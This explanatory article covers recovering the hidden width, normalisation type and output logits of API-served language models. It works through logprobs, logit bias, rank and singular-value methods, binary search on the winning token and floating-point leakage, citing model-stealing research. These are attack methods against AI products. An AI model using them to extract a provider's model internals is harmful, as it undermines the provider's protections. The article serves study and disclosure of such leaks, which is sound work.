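# Inferring the hidden architecture and internals of language models from their API outputs

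## What an API shows and what it hides

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed list of words and word fragments comes next. The companies that build the largest models mostly sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends text to the API, the company's servers run the model, and the API returns an answer. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model does, stay on the servers. Most companies also keep the model's design secret, including the number of layers, their width, and the total number of weights.

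But every answer is calculated from those weights and carries some information about their structure. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to some unavoidable ambiguity, for less than 20 US dollars in queries. Other researchers have since estimated the depth and total size of models, identified which model was answering, and detected unannounced changes. All of this work relies on black-box access, where the researcher can only send inputs and see the outputs. Someone with direct access, which many papers call white-box access, can read the weights and the numbers the model computes as it runs.

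How much a black-box method can learn depends first on which numbers the API returns, and those numbers come from the last few steps of the model's computation.

### From a prompt to a token

Software first cuts a prompt such as "The ferry leaves at" into tokens, the words and word fragments of the model's vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The model, which in nearly all current systems is a transformer, converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, transforms the list at each position, and outputs a list of the same length. The number of layers is the model's depth, $L$. The length of each list is the model's width or hidden dimension, $d$, which some papers call the embedding size. In the first LLaMA models, whose designs Meta published, $d$ ranges from 4,096 to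 8,192.

After the last layer the model rescales the list at the final position, and the outcome is the hidden state $h$: $d$ numbers that contain everything the model will use to choose the next token. One step remains before probabilities. The output matrix $W$ has a row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the hidden state gives

$$z = Wh,$$

a list with one raw score, or logit, per token. In the first LLaMA models that list has 32,000 entries, all computed from a hidden state of at most 8,192 numbers. Most of the methods for measuring width exploit this mismatch.

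The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "noon", "six" and "dawn", and the model gave them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

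Adding 5 to every logit changes the exponentials to 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4 and their total to 1,648.5, but the probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding any constant $c$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. The probabilities therefore preserve the gaps between logits but not their overall level, however many of them a user collects.

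### Logprobs and the settings that change them

APIs that report probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, or logprobs. In the ferry example these are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Each is the token's logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of the total, so the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits. Subtracting each list's own average therefore gives 1, 0, −1 for both the logits and the logprobs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this step to treat a full set of logprobs as a set of centred logits.

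Few APIs return a full set of logprobs. An API with top-k logprobs returns only the $k$ most likely tokens and their logprobs. With $k = 2$, the user of the toy model would see "noon" and "six" and could subtract their probabilities from 1 to find that "dawn" has probability 0.090. With a real vocabulary and $k = 20$, subtraction gives only the combined probability of roughly 100,000 other tokens.

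Users can change the calculation with two more settings. The first, temperature $T$, divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 2$ the toy logits become 1, 0.5 and 0 and the probabilities flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, so unlikely tokens turn up more often. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 as the maximum on most current APIs. It assumes that the reported logprobs reflect the chosen temperature, whereas *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs at $T = 1$. The difference doesn't matter to a user who knows $T$, because multiplying the gaps between temperature-scaled logprobs by $T$ restores the gaps between the original logits.

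Logit bias lets the user add a chosen number to the logits of specific tokens. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which in most cases blocks a token, to 100, which makes the model choose it exclusively. Small values are more informative. Adding 2 to the logit of "dawn" changes the three scores to 2, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. "Dawn" moves from third place to joint first, so its logprob now appears in a top-2 list. Because a bias of 2 produced a tie with "noon", the original gap between them must have been 2.

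### Levels of access

The table sets out what each kind of API would give a user who sends the ferry prompt once and draws "noon".

| Access | What the user gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | "noon" | Every probability |
| One logprob | "noon", −0.408 | The logprobs of all tokens that the model did not draw |
| Top-k logprobs ($k = 2$) | "noon", −0.408; "six", −1.408 | Individual logprobs below rank $k$ |
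| Top-k logprobs with logit bias | The same list, recomputed after the user raises or lowers chosen tokens | The hidden state and the output matrix, except for what the user can infer from many logprobs |
| Full logits | 2, 1, 0 | The hidden state, the output matrix and the layers below, again except by inference |
| Weights (direct access) | $h$, $W$ and the contents of every layer | Nothing in the model, though the training data may still be secret |

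Each call gives a user much more information in the second row than in the first. A user who sees only text can estimate the probability of "noon" by sending the prompt repeatedly and counting, but even 1,000 draws leave a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A single logprob gives the figure in one call, apart from rounding and a small fluctuation between identical requests. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API provided full logits. They studied that case because a user who can reconstruct full logits from a more limited API can then proceed as if the API had returned them.

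Real APIs do not always fit one row. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest found that the model accepted logit bias but not logprobs. Carlini and colleagues had already analysed that combination as a possible future restriction. Response time can be measured in every row, because even an API that returns only text takes measurable time to respond. Response time is a side channel, meaning that it leaks information through something other than the answer itself. Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their analysis by assumption, while Ellis and colleagues use it to estimate depth and parameter count.

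### What developers withhold, and why

In 2023, OpenAI and Google made secrecy about their models' design an explicit policy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute and training method, and Google's report on PaLM 2 omits the model size and architecture (both quoted by Carlini and colleagues). OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Carlini and colleagues explain that the models are expensive to train and that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

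The commercial reason for withholding width, depth and parameter count is easy to believe, since together they determine what a model costs to run and affect how capable it is. The safety reason is harder to assess for these facts. Carlini and colleagues had a strong incentive to stress the danger of what they had recovered, but they wrote only that recovering the final layer makes a model slightly less of a black box and might help future attacks.

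The information available to customers has changed little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists, under "Model details", the types of input and output, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens (the most text the model can handle at once), a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. The page doesn't give the model's width, depth or parameter count. Ellis and colleagues say that commercial providers normally leave out such details.

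Outsiders have their own reasons for wanting to know what an API hides. Developers build products on a named model and expect it to stay the same, and researchers need to reproduce results. Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators who assess a model once assume the provider will keep serving that same model.

### What current APIs return

OpenAI's documentation indicates that access to logprobs and temperature varies within the GPT-6 family. These models can work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting named reasoning effort controls how much of this they do. In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, logprobs and top-k logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, which the guide ranks highest for intelligence, and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so neither offers logprobs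 or an adjustable temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have the setting, and the guide's wording implies that they still accept these parameters when reasoning is off.

The restriction is older than GPT-6. In another developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a participant quoted the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

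Logit bias is less clear. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its request formats, still lists the option, with the familiar range of −100 to 100, and warns that support differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The GPT-6 guide does not include logit bias among the parameters to remove. So the two pages leave open whether Astra accepts it. (A sample request on the reference page names a "gpt-6.2-astra", so the guide may also lag behind the product line.)

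Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini API on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google seems to have since removed them from newer models, though the evidence is customers' posts on its developer forum, which are weaker evidence than documentation. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer posted an error message that logprobs were not supported for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although the same request had worked until that day. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, while the older 2.5 Flash still returned them, and asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision.

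### Three accounts of the market

Three papers from October 2025 to July 2026 give accounts of API access that seem to conflict. Finlayson and colleagues reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer logprobs, and only for a handful of models. Two months later, Chauvin and colleagues reported that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs. An endpoint is one address at which a provider serves one named model. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now expose a single logprob for each token the model produces and no longer allow logit bias.

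Much of the conflict disappears once endpoints are distinguished from developers. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. They got valid answers from 710, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Many of the providers on OpenRouter host open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a Llama model served by five hosts counts five times. The team went on to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers through logprobs. Two hosting companies, Chutes and Nebius, accounted for 107 of these, and OpenAI and xAI together had 33. Google and Anthropic were not among the ten providers. So 23% of endpoints can return logprobs even if very few major developers offer them on their own models.

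It may also be slightly too low, because the test asked for only one token of output. On OpenRouter, OpenAI had begun to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, so the test may have missed them even though they return logprobs through OpenAI's own API.

The claim that only OpenAI offered logprobs is too strong. Google had announced them for Gemini three months before Finlayson and colleagues published. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that every available xAI model returned them, though newer xAI models may not.

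The claim by Ellis and colleagues has the weakest support. They cite Carlini and colleagues for the restriction, who report only that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 to block or hinder the attack described in their paper. Finlayson and colleagues, writing a year and a half after those changes, still describe OpenAI's APIs as accepting logit bias. Chauvin and colleagues saw more than one logprob per token where logprobs were available, with 5 from Fireworks and Azure, 8 from xAI and 20 from the other providers. Ellis and colleagues ran their experiments on 32 open-source models that they hosted themselves, so their results do not depend on the claim. The single logprob is best read as a deliberately strict assumption about what an outsider can see.

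OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra, returns no logprobs, so an outside researcher has only text, response times and perhaps logit bias to work with. Many hosts of open-weight models return 20 logprobs per token, but the widths of those models are already public.

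## Finding a model's width from the rank of its outputs

A user can measure a model's width by collecting enough of its outputs. The model calculates all its logits from a much shorter hidden state, so they cannot all vary independently, and the number of independent ways they vary is normally the width. To count these ways, the user needs lists of logits or logprobs that cover more tokens than the width. The API may return such lists, or the user may rebuild them from more limited outputs.

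Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, where they argued that language models were too narrow to represent natural language accurately. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used the same limit to measure the width of secret models, as did Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

### A model with four tokens

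Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens, a width of 2 and the output matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two logits are simply the two entries of the hidden state. The third logit is their sum and the fourth is their difference. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
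| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| Third | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

The third list of logits is twice the first minus the second. A user could discover this without knowing $W$ or any hidden state. The relation holds because the hidden states are related in the same way, and multiplying by $W$ preserves sums and multiples. Every pair of numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so every output of this model will be a combination of the first two lists.

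We can also treat the four logits as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. This model's outputs all lie on a plane through the origin, where $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$ and $z_4 = z_1 - z_2$. Finlayson and colleagues call the subspace that contains all of a model's outputs its image. For LLaMA 7B, the image has 4,096 dimensions in a space of 32,000, so every list of logits satisfies 27,904 independent linear equations. These equations depend on $W$, and another model's outputs almost never satisfy them, so the image can also be used to identify a model.

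### The rank lemma

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Suppose a user sends $n$ prompts and sets the resulting lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix whose columns are the $n$ hidden states, then $Q = WH$, and

$$\operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d.$$

Let $w_1, \dots, w_d$ be the columns of $W$. A hidden state with entries $h_1, \dots, h_d$ gives the logits $h_1 w_1 + \dots + h_d w_d$. Every column of $Q$ is therefore a linear combination of these $d$ columns, so at most $d$ columns of $Q$ can be linearly independent.

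The rank of $Q$ equals $d$ exactly when $W$ and $H$ both have rank $d$. If $H$ has rank $d$, the hidden states span all of $d$-dimensional space, so the columns of $Q$ span the same space as the columns of $W$. That space has $d$ dimensions if $W$ also has rank $d$. If either matrix has rank below $d$, so does $Q$, because a product never has a higher rank than either of its factors.

The condition on $H$ depends partly on the user, who has to send at least $d$ sufficiently varied prompts. In the toy model, two prompts with hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 2) give logits of (2, 1, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 6, 2). Because the second list is double the first, the user would wrongly conclude that the width was 1. Carlini and colleagues used random prompts and considered such a failure very unlikely in a real model, since either the hidden states for all the prompts would have to fall in a smaller subspace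 or one column of $W$ would have to be a combination of the others.

It is easy to tell when there are too few prompts, because the rank keeps rising with each new one. When Carlini and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a width of 2,048, the rank stopped rising only after they had sent more than 2,048 prompts. Finlayson and colleagues therefore keep adding prompts until the number of prompts exceeds the rank by 100.

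Almost any selection of more than $d$ tokens, where $d$ is the model's width, gives the same rank as the whole vocabulary. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the user can therefore collect over 90% fewer logits per prompt.

### Logprobs in place of logits

Logprobs equal the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy model the constants are 3.494, 4.351 and 4.412.

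| Prompt | Logprobs | Logprobs minus their average |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1.494, −2.494, −0.494, −2.494) | (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75) |
| Second | (−3.351, −1.351, −0.351, −6.351) | (−0.5, 1.5, 2.5, −3.5) |
| Third | (−1.412, −5.412, −2.412, −0.412) | (1, −3, 0, 2) |

Twice the first list of logprobs minus the second is (0.363, −3.637, −0.637, 1.363), which differs from the third list by 1.775 in all four places. Every other output is therefore a combination of the first two and the list (1, 1, 1, 1), so the rank is 3 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues proved that, in general, adding a constant to each output changes the rank by at most 1, because each shifted output is a combination of the original outputs and a list of ones.

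Subtracting each list's average removes the extra dimension. In the last column of the table, twice the first list minus the second again gives the third exactly. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) write this centring as multiplication by a matrix $C$, so that $d = \operatorname{rank}(CWH)$. Centring would remove a real dimension only if the image contained the list of ones, which would be a coincidence in a trained model.

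The user has to take logarithms of the probabilities first. The exponential in the softmax function bends the flat image into a curved surface, so the raw probabilities do not lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace in the ordinary sense.

### Counting dimensions in imprecise data

Rounding breaks the exact relations between the lists of logits. If the last logit of the third prompt came back as 4.01 instead of 4, no combination of the first two lists would match the third, so the rank would strictly be 3 even though the model's width is 2.

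Researchers therefore look at singular values. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the data and assigns each a singular value, which measures how strongly the data extend along it. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The exact logits of the toy model have singular values of 6.71, 5.48 and 0. With the error of 0.01, they become 6.71, 5.48 and 0.0024. The third is no longer zero, but the second is about 2,300 times as large as the third, while the first is only 1.2 times as large as the second.

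Carlini and colleagues turned this contrast into a rule. With the singular values in descending order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, their estimate of the width is the position of the largest ratio between neighbours:

$$\hat d = \arg\max_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{i+1}}.$$

The result is a numerical rank, the number of directions that stand out from the rounding errors. Yang and colleagues had earlier counted the singular values above the expected rounding error, which works for researchers who know the precision of their own calculations. An outsider may not know whether a company runs its model with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but the ratio rule doesn't require a threshold based on that precision.

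The rule fails when errors are as large as the weakest real direction. Corrupted outputs can also inflate the estimate, because each one can add a dimension. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that 504 corrupted outputs would make a model with a width of 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600, and they suspect a similar problem affected one of their measurements of a commercial model. Ellis and colleagues, who worked with much sparser data, found no clear gap and needed a more complex rule.

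### Tests on models of known width

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models with known widths. They gave it full logits, so the test did not cover the harder task of getting logits from a restricted API.

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
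| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are within 1 of the true width, and the method is as accurate on the largest model as on models a tenth of its size. Finlayson and colleagues also tested smaller Pythia models, with widths between 512 and 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the true width each time.

GPT-2 Small is the exception. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues collected hidden states directly from the model for 10,000 prompts. At the model's default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. When they repeated the calculation with 64-bit numbers, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. The method had correctly counted the dimensions that the model uses to any noticeable extent.

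An outsider could not have run that check, but might have been suspicious of 757, because developers tend to choose widths that are multiples of a large power of two. Ellis and colleagues therefore round their estimates to the nearest multiple of 128. This helps with rough estimates, and would correct 757 to 768. But it can make a precise estimate worse when the true width is not a multiple of 128. For GPT-2 XL, whose width is 1,600, rounding would change the estimate from 1,599 to 1,536.

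The readings of 1,599 and 2,047 are each one less than the true width, possibly because of the normalisation step just before the output matrix. Most models use one of two kinds. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the list's average from every entry, divides by the spread, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The subtraction makes the entries sum to zero, so the last entry follows from the others and one dimension is lost. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) skips the subtraction.

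LayerNorm's bias normally restores the lost dimension. With three entries, the lists (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) lie on the plane of lists that sum to zero. Adding a bias of (0, 0, 1) turns them into (1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which sum to 1. All the shifted lists lie on a plane that misses the origin, so their linear combinations fill all three dimensions. Carlini and colleagues found that every LayerNorm model they surveyed used the bias, so in theory none should lose a dimension.

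The evidence doesn't settle why two readings were short. Both come from models with LayerNorm, where one dimension depends entirely on the bias, but Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm and its reading was exactly 4,096. The margin of ±1 alone could account for the difference.

The missing dimension can be used to tell whether a model has LayerNorm or RMSNorm. If the user subtracts one output from all the others, the bias cancels, because $Wh_i - Wh_0 = W(h_i - h_0)$. The rank of the differences is then $d - 1$ for a model with LayerNorm and $d$ for one with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues used this to distinguish GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, from LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. For models running at less than 32-bit precision, they had to subtract the average of all outputs instead of a single one. They also tested Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that unusually combines RMSNorm with biases,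 and did not misclassify it as a LayerNorm model.

### When rank and width differ

The method measures the rank of the output matrix, which a developer can make differ from the width of the layers. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models whose layers were all 4,096 wide but whose output matrices had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The method would give a width of 32 for the lowest-rank model. Hiding the width this way would make training much less efficient, though. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with one sixteenth of the training.

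A provider can more easily make a model look wider than it is than make it look narrower. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding columns to its output matrix and feeding them random noise. The added columns were weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

A developer could also abandon the single output matrix. Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, in which the model computes a probability distribution from each of several hidden states and averages them. Averaging probabilities is not a linear operation on the logits, so the rank lemma no longer applies. On a standard collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000, the outputs of their ordinary model with a width of 400 had a rank of 400, while those of a mixture model with a width of 280 had a rank of 9,981. The mixture model also predicted text better, but in most settings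 it took two to three times as long to train.

Yang and colleagues thought the extra rank was worth it because, if the true next-word probabilities of a language need a rank well above $d$, an ordinary model must get some contexts wrong. Recent evidence makes this less of a worry. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a matrix of rank $d$ could fit the word frequencies in its samples much more closely than even the largest trained models did, though the result may not hold for larger samples. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough, in principle, to give the most likely token its correct probability. They find that the harm occurs during training, when the output matrix discards 95–99% of the norm of the error signal before it reaches the layers below.

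Godey and Artzi observe that even new architectures for the hidden layers still end in a single linear mapping followed by a softmax. They want that to change, but a new output layer would hide the width only if it broke the linear relation between hidden state and logits. Models that read and write single bytes are already a partial exception. Their vocabulary of a few hundred entries is smaller than the usual width, and it limits the rank of the outputs, so the rank doesn't reveal the width.

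### From width to size

Width matters to outsiders largely because it hints at the total number of parameters. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a blog post about Finlayson and colleagues' method, explains the connection: most of the weights in a layer sit in a few matrices whose sides are roughly the width, so the weights per layer grow with $d^2$. Ellis and colleagues give a formula for models built like LLaMA. Without a negligible term for normalisation, it is

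$$P \approx 2vd + L\,(2 + 2r + 3f)\,d^2,$$

where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $L$ the depth. The first term covers the output matrix and the matching table that converts input tokens into lists of numbers. Inside the brackets, $2 + 2r$ counts the attention weights, which move information between positions, and $3f$ counts the feed-forward weights, which transform the list at each position. The ratios $r$ and $f$ are design choices.

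For LLaMA 3 8B, $r$ is 1/4 and $f$ is 3.5, so each layer has about $13d^2$ weights. With $d = 4096$ and 32 layers, that comes to 6.98 billion weights. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens adds 1.05 billion, for a total of 8 billion. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters.

However, the rank of the outputs doesn't reveal the number of layers, $L$. Estimating a model's parameter count from its width works only because developers tend to increase depth and width together, and Finlayson and colleagues note that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. The first LLaMA models follow this pattern. The 65B model is twice as wide as the 7B model, which quadruples the weights per layer, and it also has more layers, so the total rises about ninefold. But developers don't have to follow the pattern. The models that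 Godey and Artzi trained for their experiment were 4,096 wide but had only six layers and 2 billion parameters.

The inference fails more badly for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model above had eight experts per layer, each as large as its present feed-forward block, and used two for each token. By the same formula, it would have about 47 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active for any one token. Its width would still be 4,096. Each layer adds its experts' results together, so the output matrix still receives one hidden state of the usual length, and the rank of the outputs is the same with one expert or eight.

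The largest model that Ellis and colleagues tested is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but none of the models they tested is wider than 4,096, the width of LLaMA 7B.

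## Reconstructing full outputs from a restricted API

The rank method needs logits for more tokens than the model's width, which is several thousand in a large model, but an API with top-k logprobs returns 20 at most. A user can get the rest by using logit bias to push different tokens into the returned list. Repeating this on the same prompt, a few tokens at a time, covers the whole vocabulary and gives the full output. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned five logprobs and let users bias up to 300 tokens per request. Carlini and colleagues and, independently, Finlayson and colleagues used these two features to measure the width of commercial models.

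### The reference token

If the API returned raw logits, the user could add a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token, read its logit and subtract $B$. This is harder with logprobs because the bias also changes the softmax denominator, which shifts every token's logprob by the same unknown amount. The user can cancel this shift by comparing the biased token's logprob with that of a second token that has no bias.

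Let $R$ be the model's most likely token for the prompt, with logit $z_R$, and let $i$ be the token of interest, with logit $z_i$. The user adds $B$ to token $i$ alone. If $S$ is the new sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary, the API returns

$$y_R = z_R - \log S, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - \log S.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $\log S$ and leaves $y_R - y_i = z_R - z_i - B$, so

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

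Take $z_R = 4$, $z_i = 1$ and $B = 5$. The bias lifts token $i$ from 1 to 6. If the vocabulary held only these two tokens, $\log S$ would be 6.127 and the API would return −2.127 for $R$ and −0.127 for $i$. The difference is −2, and adding 5 gives 3, which is the true gap between 4 and 1. Further tokens in the vocabulary would lower both logprobs equally and leave the answer at 3. (Carlini and colleagues print the formula with $-B$, which would give −7. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the correct sign.)

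The reference token takes up one of the five visible places, so each query reveals four new logits (0.25 queries per logit). For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering every logit for a single prompt takes 25,000 queries, though finding only the model's width takes far fewer.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get more logits from each request. They gave one token a bias so large that the model generated it repeatedly, and gave four others a smaller bias, enough for the API to return their logprobs but not enough for the model to generate them. Each repetition lengthens the text and so effectively creates a new prompt, for which the API returns the logprobs of the same four tokens. A request that generates $m$ tokens therefore yields $4m$ logits. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for the tokens of the prompt itself, which was even more convenient, but the company removed that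 option in 2023.

### When only one logprob is visible

The reference token is convenient but not necessary. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, and adding $B$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^B$. In the example, the API would return a probability of 0.881 for the biased token, or odds of 7.389. Dividing by $e^5$ (148.4) gives odds of 0.0498 and a probability of 0.047, which matches the softmax probability for a logit of 1 against a logit of 4. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* derives a full output this way, with one request per token.

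The same algebra extends to five tokens at once, which in theory reduces the number of queries per logit to 0.2. In practice this is less accurate than using a reference token, because a bias large enough to lift very unlikely tokens leaves almost no probability for the rest of the vocabulary, and the calculation depends on that remainder. With $B = 100$ in the example, the probability of token $i$ would differ from 1 by less than $10^{-42}$. The computer would round it to 1, making the calculated odds infinite. Both teams ran into this instability and went back to the reference token for their main measurements.

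Carlini and colleagues then considered a much stricter API, which returns only the top logprob and lets users lower a token's logit by exactly 1 or leave it alone. An unlikely token would never appear in the output at all. However, lowering it frees a little probability, and the top token gets a share. If $y_R$ and $y_R'$ are the top token's logprobs before and after the change, the hidden token's original probability is

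$$p_i = \frac{1 - e^{\,y_R - y_R'}}{1 - 1/e}.$$

In the example, the top token's probability rises from 0.953 to 0.982. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.970, which is 0.030 less than 1, and dividing that difference by 0.632 gives 0.047 again. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top token's probability would change by less than one part in a million, so small rounding errors would ruin the estimate.

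### When only the winning token is visible

A user can recover the logits even from an API that returns no probabilities, if it accepts logit bias. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the token with the highest score. In the example, token $i$ overtakes $R$ once its bias exceeds 3. A user who tried biases of 5, 2.5 and 3.75 would see the model choose $i$, then $R$, then $i$ again, so the threshold must lie between 2.5 and 3.75. Each further request halves the interval.

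Searching this way for each token in turn is slow. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it takes 800,000 requests per output for a vocabulary of 100,000, a maximum bias of 100 and an error of one millionth. That figure seems too low. It corresponds to 8 requests per token, the base-10 logarithm of 100 million (the maximum bias divided by the error). A search by halving needs the base-2 logarithm, which is about 27, so the total would be closer to 2.7 million.

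Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by biasing many tokens in the same request. If the API returns token $k$, then $z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j$ for every other token $j$, where $b$ is the bias added to each token, so one answer constrains hundreds of logits at once. An answer that could be any of 300 tokens carries up to 8.2 bits of information, compared with at most one bit when only two tokens are possible. The search works best when every token has a similar chance of being returned.

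Tests of the methods compared the recovered logits with the true ones and counted the bits on which the two agreed, with each extra bit of agreement halving the error.

| Visible output | Method | Bits of agreement | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 logprobs | Five logits from five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob | Lowering one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
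| Winning token | Halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Winning token | Many tokens, each biased to the middle of its interval | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Winning token | Many tokens, with similar chances of winning | 18.0 | 3.7 |

When the API hides logprobs, recovering each logit takes about 15 times as many queries, but the result is still precise. The best search that uses only the winning token is far more accurate than the method that uses one logprob, because comparing two scores doesn't require detecting a tiny change in a probability.

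That search can be improved only slightly if the logits are unrelated. Carlini and colleagues divided the information in a list of logits by the most that one answer can carry, which gives a lower bound of about 3 queries per logit at 18 bits. But the bound assumes logits are independent and spread evenly over the permitted range. Real logits cluster, and all of them are computed from a much shorter hidden state, so a method that exploited either fact could use fewer queries.

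### The constant shared by all the logits

These methods recover the differences between logits but not the constant added to all of them, which in exact arithmetic affects neither the probabilities nor which token ranks first. However, computers round sums, and Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding can reveal the constant even when the API returns only the top token.

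The effect comes from how computers store numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, the values just above a power of two are twice as far apart as the values just below it. Chen and Gong give the example of two tokens with logits of 30 and 28, compared with the same tokens at 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The user adds 2 to the leading token's logit and 4.0000014 to the other's. In the first case, the leader reaches 32 and the other token's sum, slightly above 32, rounds down to 32, so they tie and the leader wins if the server's tie-breaking rule favours it. In the second case, both sums are close to 31.875, where the spacing is fine enough to preserve the small excess, so the other token wins.

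Chen and Gong repeat such comparisons to recover two original logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the range of the logits is known in advance. Without a precise range, they use a broader search that takes longer. They tested this search on their own servers with a small Qwen model, and it succeeded on all 128 test prompts in each of three widely used serving programs, with an average of 118.5 requests per prompt.

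They didn't test a commercial service, and the method could easily fail on one because it requires exactly the same logits on every request. When Chen and Gong changed the number of prompts that a server processed together, the logits changed slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed. A server can also suppress the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds the bias. An outsider doesn't need the constant to measure width, though it helps recover the output matrix.

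### An API that answers inconsistently

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues had to deal with OpenAI's API returning different logprobs for identical requests. Reconstructing a full output takes thousands of requests, and pieces of several slightly different outputs don't combine into one that the model actually computed.

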